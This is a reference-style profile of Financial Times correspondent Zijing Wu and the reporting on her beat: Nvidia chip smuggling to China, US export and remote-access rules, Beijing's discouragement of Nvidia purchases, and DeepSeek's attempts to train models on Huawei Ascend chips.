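# Zijing Wu, Financial Times technology correspondent in Hong Kong

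## From Bloomberg to start-up investing to the Financial Times

Zijing Wu covers Asian technology for the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, and runs its Hong Kong bureau. Much of her work concerns Chinese artificial intelligence, including the chips, the companies, the people who build the models, and the efforts of the US and Chinese governments to control all of these. She joined the FT in early 2025. Within months, the US had tightened and then loosened its rules on selling AI chips to China, and Beijing had begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying American chips.

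Companies don't announce that they have bought banned chips, and Chinese regulators seldom explain why they have called a founder in for a meeting. So a reporter on this beat works from contracts, company documents and unnamed sources, whom the paper describes with phrases such as "familiar with the matter". Readers can rarely check such a story on the day it comes out, though sometimes they can a year later.

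Wu holds a bachelor's degree from Fudan University in Shanghai and a master's degree from City University London. She reported for Bloomberg News in London and Hong Kong for six years, then spent a decade at Meridian Capital as an investment manager and investment director. This history comes from *Financial Times hires Wu to cover Asia tech* (Roush, 2025), a short notice published on 8 February 2025 by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. The notice gives no dates for the earlier jobs. Counting back from its publication suggests that she joined Bloomberg around 2009 and moved to Meridian around 2015, though the durations are round figures and either date could be off by a year or so.

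The Marketing Society, a membership network for marketers, has an undated profile of her with a few more details. At Bloomberg she covered billionaires and deals such as takeovers and mergers. At Meridian she invested in Chinese start-ups and, according to the profile, played a key role in their growth. Professional biographies often contain such claims, and this one can't be checked because the profile doesn't name any of the start-ups. The profile also lists both of her FT titles, Hong Kong bureau chief and Asia tech correspondent, and describes the bureau job as "one more hat" in addition to her writing. Roush mentioned only the technology beat, so she probably became bureau chief some time after joining the paper.

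The two profiles cover little beyond her employment. Neither includes a dated article from her Bloomberg years or any remarks by Wu about her beat or AI. They also don't explain why she left journalism or came back, or connect her years as an investor with her later reporting.

### Colleagues and shared bylines

Two articles from 2026 give some idea of the range of Wu's "Asia technology" coverage. *China's genius plan to win the AI race is already paying off*, a feature published on 1 February under her name alone, describes the "genius classes", the selective science streams in Chinese high schools. An article published on 21 July covers Beijing's consultations with companies on how to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and most promising start-ups. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, credited the second article to Wu and Ryan McMorrow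 in a list of press articles on China.

Eleanor Olcott, who covers a similar beat to Wu's, is the FT's China technology correspondent in Beijing and previously worked in Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to her profile at CKGSB, a Chinese business school. The profile doesn't mention any work with Wu.

A joint byline gives reporters shared credit for an article without showing who found the sources, read the documents or wrote the text. The order of the names is a poor guide to this, so the fact that Wu's name comes before McMorrow's on the Hoover list doesn't mean the story was mainly hers. Praise or blame for a story with a joint byline therefore belongs to all its reporters, and to the editors who decided that the evidence was good enough to print.

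Authorship is harder to trace when other outlets pick up a story, because they usually credit the newspaper and leave out the reporters' names. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), for example, opens with the FT's report that Beijing had barred two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country, and attributes it to "the Financial Times" and the paper's three sources. The Bloomberg article therefore does not show whether Hannah Murphy, another FT technology reporter, shared the byline with Wu. Many people see FT stories only second-hand because the originals are behind a paywall, and they can easily assume that any FT scoop about Chinese AI came from whichever correspondent now covers the subject.

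### The 2024 story on censorship tests

One story is especially easy to misattribute to Wu. On 17 July 2024, Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu in Beijing reported for the FT that Chinese officials were testing AI models to make sure that they "embody core socialist values". The story appeared more than six months before Roush announced Wu's appointment, but the subject fits her beat, and one of the two reporters has since shared a byline with her. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, preserves the byline and long extracts.

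McMorrow and Hu reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had required large technology companies and start-ups, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI, to submit their AI models to a government review. Officials asked each model a long series of questions, many of them about politically sensitive matters and President Xi Jinping, and judged the answers. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the reporters that a special team had carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its peers what they had done, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

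To prepare for the test, developers first removed problematic material from the training data and built a database of sensitive keywords. Under official guidance from February 2024, they were to collect thousands of sensitive words and questions and update the keywords every week. Under the same guidance, a model should decline no more than 5 per cent of the test questions, so developers needed one that could answer most political questions acceptably, which is much harder than blocking a list of words. The limit applied only to the tests, and in ordinary use most Chinese chatbots still refused to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989.

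The account relies on several people involved in the process, most of them unnamed, and on published guidance, which makes it better supported than a story based on unnamed sources alone. Victor Mair, who wrote the blog post, predicted that testing of this kind would doom China's AI efforts to "abject failure". His prediction has not held up well. Two years later, the Hoover Institution's list included a Wall Street Journal article headlined "Top American AI Execs Sound Alarm on Chinese Models".

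Whether Wu has written about these tests since joining the FT is unclear. The 2024 reporting, in any case, is not hers.

### What the chips do

Most of the disputes Wu covers are ultimately about computing power. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which Nvidia built its business, does thousands at once. A GPU also needs fast memory, or it sits idle waiting for data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) describes rapid growth in computing and memory performance, and links the demand for it to large AI models and to rivalry between companies and between countries. US export controls forbid or license the sale of advanced chips to China.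 The US government justifies them on national security grounds, because it wants to slow military and commercial advances by potential adversaries.

AI companies use the chips for training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and for inference, in which the finished model does tasks such as answering a chatbot user's question. (OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, carries an FT extract with much the same definitions.) Training a leading model can require thousands of chips to work together for weeks, constantly exchanging results, so a slow connection or unstable software can hold up the whole run. Inference is easier to split up, because different groups of chips can serve different users.

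A chip can therefore be good enough for inference and still fail at training. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that this happened to the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, when it tried to train a new model on Huawei chips. Huawei's AI chips, called Ascend, are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. They are made by SMIC, which Fortune (2025) describes as China's largest semiconductor company. A claim that a Chinese chip has "caught up" with an American one may be true for only one of these two jobs, training or inference.

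Two Nvidia products come up repeatedly. The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China, with performance reduced to stay within the US limits of the time. The B200 is a newer and far more powerful chip. Large American technology companies favour it for training models, and Washington bans its sale to China, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Whether an H20 sale was legal depended on the month and on whether Nvidia had a licence. Selling a B200 to a buyer in China was illegal throughout 2025, so the FT was describing a black market when it reported that distributors there were openly offering the chip, as summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025).

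### US chip rules since April 2025

The US first imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. It tightened and widened them a year later, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in its work on chip smuggling. The controls apply to sales. They do not include any check on where a chip ends up after delivery, a gap that Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose to close with a radio link built into the chip's own package. Wu arrived at the FT just before the rules entered their least settled period:

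- April 2025: the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20 as well, the chip that Nvidia had made in order to comply with the earlier rules.
- August 2025: Washington granted Nvidia and its American rival AMD licences to sell their China-specific chips, the H20 among them, on condition that they hand over 15 per cent of the revenue, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- 8 December 2025: President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip of the same generation as the H20. On the same day, The Wire China (2026) noted, the Justice Department made public a case against a US-based operation that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China.
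- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers the controls, put a more flexible policy for reviewing such licence applications into its rules.

In nine months, the US went from restricting a deliberately weakened chip to permitting a considerably better one. But it kept the controls. In October 2026, the owner of a Californian server business was arrested over an alleged scheme to route Nvidia hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Rajaraman and colleagues.

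A report that Nvidia could not sell a particular chip to China could have been correct in May 2025 and out of date by the end of August. Even with a US licence, sales also depend on the Chinese government. Beijing moved to restrict purchases of Nvidia products after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the US did not sell China even its "third-best" chips.

By May 2026 China was refusing import permits for the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had introduced to comply with US rules. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* reported that Chinese AI buyers had been using the card in place of the H200, which they could not get. Trump had said five months earlier that Nvidia could sell them the H200.

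Chinese AI companies have meanwhile learned to live with the shortage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around a big Chinese AI conference, describes scarce computing power as a "managed condition rather than a crisis". But the companies still want more high-end chips, and their engineers spend time adapting models to domestic ones. Several of the people consulted said they were now less concerned about tariffs and complained mainly about export controls and the US blacklisting of Chinese companies.

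## How Chinese companies obtained restricted Nvidia chips

In 2025, Chinese companies had two main ways to get better chips than US rules allowed. They could buy smuggled chips inside China or rent time on chips in another country. The FT reported on smuggling in July that year and on renting in November. Smuggling was a crime under US law, while renting was mostly legal.

### The $1bn estimate

On 24 July 2025, Wu and Eleanor Olcott reported that at least $1bn worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. According to a Reuters summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, their report was based on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. Distributors from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces had sold B200s and two older restricted chips, the H100 and H200. The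 B200 buyers included suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI companies.

A contract records what a buyer and a seller agreed, and filings can show that a company exists and who owns it. Neither proves that the goods arrived, so the account of the deliveries probably depends on the people with direct knowledge. The FT also published pictures of boxed server racks, bearing Supermicro and ASUS logos, that sellers in China were advertising on social media. According to Engadget, both manufacturers denied knowing how their products had got there, and the FT did not accuse them of involvement. Reuters could not independently verify the FT's report.

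The $1bn figure comes from contracts the FT reviewed. Export Compliance Daily quotes the FT as saying the shipments in them were "estimated to be more than" that amount. The estimate is too low if the reporters saw only some of the contracts, which seems almost certain in an illegal trade. The words "at least" allow for that, but not for the estimate being too high, which it is if some of the deals fell through, or if the same servers were sold twice on their way to a data centre and both sales were counted.

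Deals of this kind do fall through. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a US case against three alleged conspirators, one of whom allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170m in October 2023. Most of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. A company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Someone who had seen only the first purchase order might have wrongly counted the $170m of servers as smuggled.

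Nobody can convert the $1bn estimate into a number of chips or an amount of computing power without knowing black-market prices, which are presumably higher than Nvidia's.

The three months run roughly from the restriction on the H20 in April to mid-July, when Nvidia said it would be allowed to resume H20 sales. The other outlets' accounts don't show that the restriction caused the smuggling. They include no figure for the months before April to compare with the $1bn, and selling a B200 to China was illegal both before and after the change. Supply may be part of the explanation, since the distributors only began selling B200s in May.

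The story stood out because Chinese buyers were getting the B200, a top product, while Washington was still arguing about the H20. A B200 in China is also unusually clear evidence of smuggling because, unlike an H20, it could not have been imported legally before April.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia told the FT that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It also said that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because data centres need service and support, which Nvidia provides only for authorised products.

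The technical point is reasonable, since an owner who can't call the manufacturer has to diagnose faults and find spare parts alone. But even if smuggled chips are a bad purchase, companies may still buy them. The argument also assumes that the buyer has a better option. In mid-2025, a Chinese company could not buy a fully supported B200, so its alternative to a smuggled one was something weaker. One Chinese distributor told the FT that "given the huge profit, arbitrators will always find a way".

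Nvidia still held this position in May 2026, when its spokesperson told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" and that the company's own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers.

Nvidia's claim to have "no evidence" looks weaker now than it did in July 2025. The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026 that Commerce began looking into possible export violations by Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June, a month before it replied to the FT.

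The reply could still have been literally true. A request for records isn't evidence of smuggling, and a company may drop a customer as a precaution. But Nvidia knew by then that US investigators were asking about one of its customers, apparently a big one. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12bn in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has proved this. The investigation was still open in November 2026, and the joint statement did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

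### What the prosecutions add

Five months after the FT's story, US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a smuggling network with links to China. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that a Houston company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160m worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The authorities seized more than $50m of chips and charged two other men.

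The words "tried to export" mean that less than $160m worth of chips may have reached China. Some retellings leave them out. The law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), says the network smuggled the full amount out of the United States.

Gatekeeper supports the FT's account of a trade in H100s and H200s and shows that smugglers were operating months before the April restriction. It is much weaker evidence for the FT's total. The scheme averaged about $20m a month over eight months, while the FT's figure implies more than $330m a month across the whole market. The two periods overlap by only a few weeks, and the Gatekeeper chips did not include B200s.

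In March 2026, federal prosecutors brought a case closer to the scale the FT reported. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, with masterminding a $2.5bn scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant. A Taiwanese broker in the case, Willy Sun, agreed in November 2026 to plead guilty to four counts and to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

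In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer, but prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China. Some may therefore have moved during or close to the three months that the FT described. If prosecutors prove the whole $2.5bn, this scheme alone will have been larger than the FT's estimate for the entire market, although probably over a longer period.

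Other cases involve different chips and customers:

- In Florida, prosecutors say that a scheme sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, by Gerut's account.
- In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers of a newer type, the B300. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises an FT report, describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. EconoTimes puts the number of servers that allegedly entered China at 74, a little over half.
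- In California, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the October arrest that Rajaraman and colleagues mention. An FBI official said that the man had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The buyers in the FT's story were suppliers to commercial data centres.

In November 2026, the Justice Department said the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. This makes the FT's $1bn figure plausible. The existence of a black market of this size is now hard to doubt, though a sceptical reader could reasonably have doubted it in July 2025.

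The court cases don't verify the FT's figure. None of them covers all the sellers in China between April and July 2025. Adding them up wouldn't help, because they span different years and mix completed shipments with failed ones. Many of the charges remain unproven, and in one case a court has excluded key evidence. A low total from the courts wouldn't refute the FT either, since prosecutors can only charge the schemes they find. Checking the figure would require the sales records of the distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui, which US courts can't easily obtain.

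### Training models abroad

On 27 November 2025 the FT reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and other leading Chinese companies were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The Reuters summary in The Sunday Guardian's *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge of the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia declined to comment. The subject fits Wu's beat and follows on from the July investigation, but the accounts by Reuters, TechSpot and Semafor don't name any reporters, so it is unconfirmed whether she wrote the story, alone or with others.

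The fullest second-hand account is from TechSpot, a technology news site. Chinese companies had been moving training to places such as Singapore and Malaysia since April, leasing computing power from non-Chinese operators who owned and ran the data centres. An executive at a Singapore data centre called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware and stay within the rules. DeepSeek was an exception because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans and could still train its models in China.

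The summaries disagree about which chips the servers used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says H20s, while TechSpot describes high-end chips from families related to the H100 and the A100. TechSpot is probably right, because an operator in Malaysia that could buy much faster chips had little reason to choose the H20. Semafor may have confused the chip the Chinese companies had lost access to with the ones they went abroad to use.

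### Why leasing was legal

A smuggler delivers a chip to a buyer whom US law bars from having it without a licence. Under a lease, the Chinese customer sends data to a computer in Malaysia and gets back a trained model. The hardware stays in Malaysia, and the Malaysian operator still owns it.

US export rules traditionally covered the export of chips but not remote use of their computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that US controls therefore did not stop data centres from offering remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would require a licence.

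Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, even one outside China. A Chinese technology company therefore couldn't have a Singapore subsidiary buy H100s without a licence, but it could rent them from a non-Chinese operator there that had bought them.

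According to TechSpot, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have treated leasing restricted computing power to Chinese customers as a violation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. So within about a month, the US government cut off sales of the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy and dropped a rule that would have made it harder for them to rent better ones.

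Some of the leases may have been less legally safe than the executive in Singapore suggested. In its guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) applied the licence requirement to chips "for" companies with headquarters or a parent in China. An operator that bought thousands of chips because one Chinese customer promised to rent them all was arguably buying them "for" that customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US officials have since made "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

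The law changed on 19 November 2026, almost a year after the FT's story. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. That is enough for modest projects but not for training a leading model, which can take thousands of chips. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

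The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk that they will be diverted. US-based companies are exempt. The July 2025 investigation had reported that the Commerce Department was discussing extra controls on countries such as Thailand, possibly as soon as that September, but they arrived 14 months after that.

The rule is also good evidence that the FT had described a real practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in places such as Malaysia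 and Thailand. Neither document names Alibaba or ByteDance, so the claim about those two companies still depends on the FT's sources. The summaries don't show how much of their training had moved abroad.

Leasing also avoids the lack of manufacturer support that Nvidia raised as a problem with smuggled chips, because an authorised operator can get that support. The drawback for Chinese companies is that the US can cut off a leased data centre by refusing a licence for its next chips, but has no such leverage over a smuggled server already running in China.

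## Beijing's push to replace Nvidia with Chinese chips

In July 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. By mid-August Chinese officials were asking the country's companies why they wanted it. Between 12 August and 17 September, the FT published three stories about this pressure and its results, the first two by Wu and Olcott.

### Questions about the H20

On 12 August Wu and Olcott reported that regulators had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to justify their orders of H20s. Other news organisations reported the story at about the same time but disagreed about how far Beijing had gone.

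A Reuters report based on three sources of its own, which the Deccan Chronicle ran as *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, says that officials met Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller companies and asked why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy Chinese ones. The officials had not ordered anyone to stop buying from Nvidia. Bloomberg described official notices that discouraged use of the H20, mainly in work for the government or national security. The Information reported the strictest measure, saying that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend all purchases of Nvidia chips.

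These versions may be partly compatible, because more than one agency was involved. MLex's *China presses tech giants to cut back on Nvidia chips* (2025) names the industry ministry alongside the internet regulator, and says some companies received guidance while others were called to meetings. But Reuters and The Information contradict each other on ByteDance and Tencent. Wu and Olcott's version is close to Reuters' more cautious one. The companies may have seen less difference between the versions, because they had good reason to treat a regulator's pointed question as advice.

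Nvidia had also asked its Chinese customers for material to submit to the US government's review, and one of Reuters' sources said Beijing feared this could expose information about their clients. In July, China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden way to get into the chip. Nvidia replied in August that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure", but did not explain why private companies shouldn't buy Chinese chips instead. China had brought in $17bn, or 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

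### The RTX Pro 6000D

The FT reported on 17 September that the internet regulator had gone further, telling companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had launched this workstation chip in July to comply with US limits, and buyers could also use it for AI. Several companies had indicated they would order tens of thousands.

The story relied on three people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg, Fortune and the newsletter Sinocism described the story without naming its reporters, so there is no basis for crediting Wu.

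An early version of the FT's report referred to "all" Nvidia AI chips. The FT removed the word, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) corrected its summary to match. Later that day, Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported the order about the RTX Pro 6000D, citing people familiar with the matter. The evidence for that order is therefore fairly strong, but there was only weak evidence for a general ban.

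The FT also reported that officials had asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to compare their chips with the Nvidia products that US rules allowed in China. The officials concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. The FT passage, quoted in Bishop (2025), *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China*, attributes this conclusion to only one source. The companies were also assessing their own products, for a government that wanted to hear that they were good. Potential customers seem to have been less convinced, since The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US, China's larger agendas* cites a Reuters report from earlier that month that big Chinese technology companies still wanted more Nvidia chips.

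Investors took the news as good for Chinese suppliers. SMIC's shares rose 7.1 per cent that day and Nvidia's fell 2.5 per cent in early trading (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*).

Bishop thought Beijing might have decided against all Nvidia chips, or might be rejecting the weak ones to get Washington to approve something better. He said that if Trump allowed much stronger chips and Beijing still kept companies from buying them in bulk, the Chinese market really was closed. Trump approved the H200 that December. Five months later Chinese buyers still couldn't get it, and Beijing was refusing import permits even for a gaming card. This suggests the market is closed but doesn't prove it, because Bishop had in mind chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and Washington may share the blame for the missing H200s.

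### DeepSeek's failed training run

In their second story, on 14 August, Olcott and Wu reported that DeepSeek had run into persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Officials had encouraged the company to use them instead of Nvidia's after it became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones.

Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train R2 on Ascend chips, but the team never completed a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. These problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch, according to Investing.com's *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025).

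The story relied on three people familiar with the matter. The accounts by Investing.com, The Decoder and Semafor include no comment from DeepSeek or Huawei. They also don't show whether all three people knew about the failed training run or each knew a different part of the story. The claim about what caused the delay is harder to support than the claim that training failed, because a model can be late for several reasons and insiders may disagree about which mattered most.

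People in the industry told the FT that Chinese chips were behind Nvidia's in stability, connections and software. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expected Huawei to catch up eventually and called its difficulties "growing pains".

DeepSeek's next release fits this account. A week after the FT's story, Goldman (2025), in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, described the new V3.1 model as optimised for Chinese chips. DeepSeek said it had chosen V3.1's eight-bit number format for domestic chips due out soon. According to The Decoder, Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had no built-in support for eight-bit numbers of this kind. So DeepSeek was preparing its models for the next generation of Chinese hardware while still training on Nvidia's.

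### Why training is harder than inference

During inference, the numbers that make up a model, called its parameters, stay fixed. A group of chips loads them, receives a prompt and calculates an answer. If one chip fails, the operator can send the request to another group.

Training repeats a longer cycle many thousands of times:

1. The chips run a batch of text through the model and measure the errors in its predictions.
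2. They work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change.
3. They combine these corrections, known as gradients, across the whole cluster.
4. They update the parameters and start on the next batch.

The chips need far more memory for this, because they must hold the gradients and many intermediate results as well as the parameters. The connections carry heavy traffic in the third step, where every chip must wait for the slowest one. The software must also handle the backward calculations.

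A team in Shenzhen later measured some of these costs. In the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), it gave further training to the largest version of DeepSeek's V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a Huawei system that links hundreds of Ascend 910C chips. The team divided the time for each training step as follows:

step time = useful calculation + exposed communication + pipeline gaps + other idle time

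Exposed communication is data transfer that the chips can't carry out in the background while they calculate. Pipeline gaps occur when chips that hold one part of the model have to wait for chips that hold another. Before the team tuned the system, communication took up 52.2 per cent of the chips' working time. Almost half of the communication time went on combining partial results and exchanging parameters and gradients.

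The software also wasted time. The programs that handle the model's attention to earlier text used about a quarter of the time not spent on communication. They spent most of that quarter moving data, while much of the chips' calculating hardware sat idle.

Training the model used only 11.67 per cent of the chips' theoretical calculating power with publicly available software settings. The team almost tripled this to 34.22 per cent on the same hardware by reorganising the work and rewriting key programs.

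Training on Nvidia chips also involves heavy communication, so the 52.2 per cent doesn't measure how far Huawei is behind. But the size of the improvement makes the FT's account easier to believe. A company that tried to train on Ascend in early 2025, when the software was less mature, could easily have had serious trouble even if the chips' specifications looked adequate. The accounts of the FT's story don't say which Ascend model DeepSeek used.

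### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. It had given Huawei several weeks with the model beforehand but had not given Nvidia or AMD the same chance, according to Reuters reporting cited in DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*. Chip makers normally use such early access to make sure a new model runs inference efficiently on their hardware. DeepSeek broke with custom by favouring Huawei, but this is little evidence of which chips it had used for training.

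Huawei announced "full support" for V4 on its Ascend chips the day the model was released, Fortune (2026) reported. DeepSeek had also adapted part of the model's design to both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, a word or piece of a word, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The parameters sit in separate "experts" spread over many chips, so the chips constantly pass tokens to one another. DeepSeek wrote software that does this while the chips calculate. It had verified its scheme for dividing the experts among chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026).

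The evidence on training is less clear. Huawei said DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, which has 284 billion parameters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Quartz (2026) notes that how the work was divided between the two suppliers is unknown. Before the release, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls. Reuters could not find out how the official knew.

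In June 2026 a research team that included Huawei announced that it had completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. A model first learns language from an enormous amount of text in pre-training, then learns to follow instructions and do particular tasks in post-training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). The team also included the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (SLAI), so *SLAI T-Rex* probably describes the same project.

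The team updated all of V4-Pro's parameters, which is a real test of the chips and their connections. But it started from a finished model and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples, whereas DeepSeek had pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. A cluster that can handle this fine-tuning may still be too slow or unreliable for pre-training.

None of this contradicts the 2025 story, which was about a particular attempt to train R2. The 2026 evidence is from a later stage, when DeepSeek and Huawei had made inference work well and had begun to use Ascend for some training. The details about Huawei's engineers and the May launch still depend on the FT's three sources.

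The division of labour that Olcott and Wu described lasted well into 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported in November that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, which it had until then used mainly for inference. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the training could take place in 2027 on the newer Ascend 950. This is a plan from unnamed sources, much as the R2 attempt once was.

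DeepSeek has confirmed that it uses Ascend chips for large-scale inference. In December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips. The system already handles substantial traffic, and in a two-hour sample it took a median of 277 milliseconds to begin an answer, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That speed is partly due to caching, which reuses earlier calculations.

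### Huawei's manufacturing limits

Huawei still can't make enough chips. *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*, a 2026 Financial Times feature, draws on interviews with more than a dozen employees, business partners and industry experts. The version on the FT's Chinese website has no main byline and credits only Xueqiao Wang, for additional reporting, so it would be wrong to attribute the feature to Wu.

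A procurement executive told the FT that almost every Chinese AI chip maker had sold out because of demand for inference. US controls keep Huawei from using the leading foreign chip factories, so it depends on Chinese ones, mainly SMIC's. SMIC is expanding and Huawei has new production lines of its own, but demand still exceeds supply. When DeepSeek released V4, it warned that its capacity to serve the model would be limited until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to the South China Morning Post.

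Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of the Ascend 950's processors and memory stacks meet their target specifications. Huawei sorts the parts by quality and sells the weaker ones together as lower-grade versions of the chip. This reduces waste but doesn't give Huawei more top-grade chips. Shan and Patel still expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

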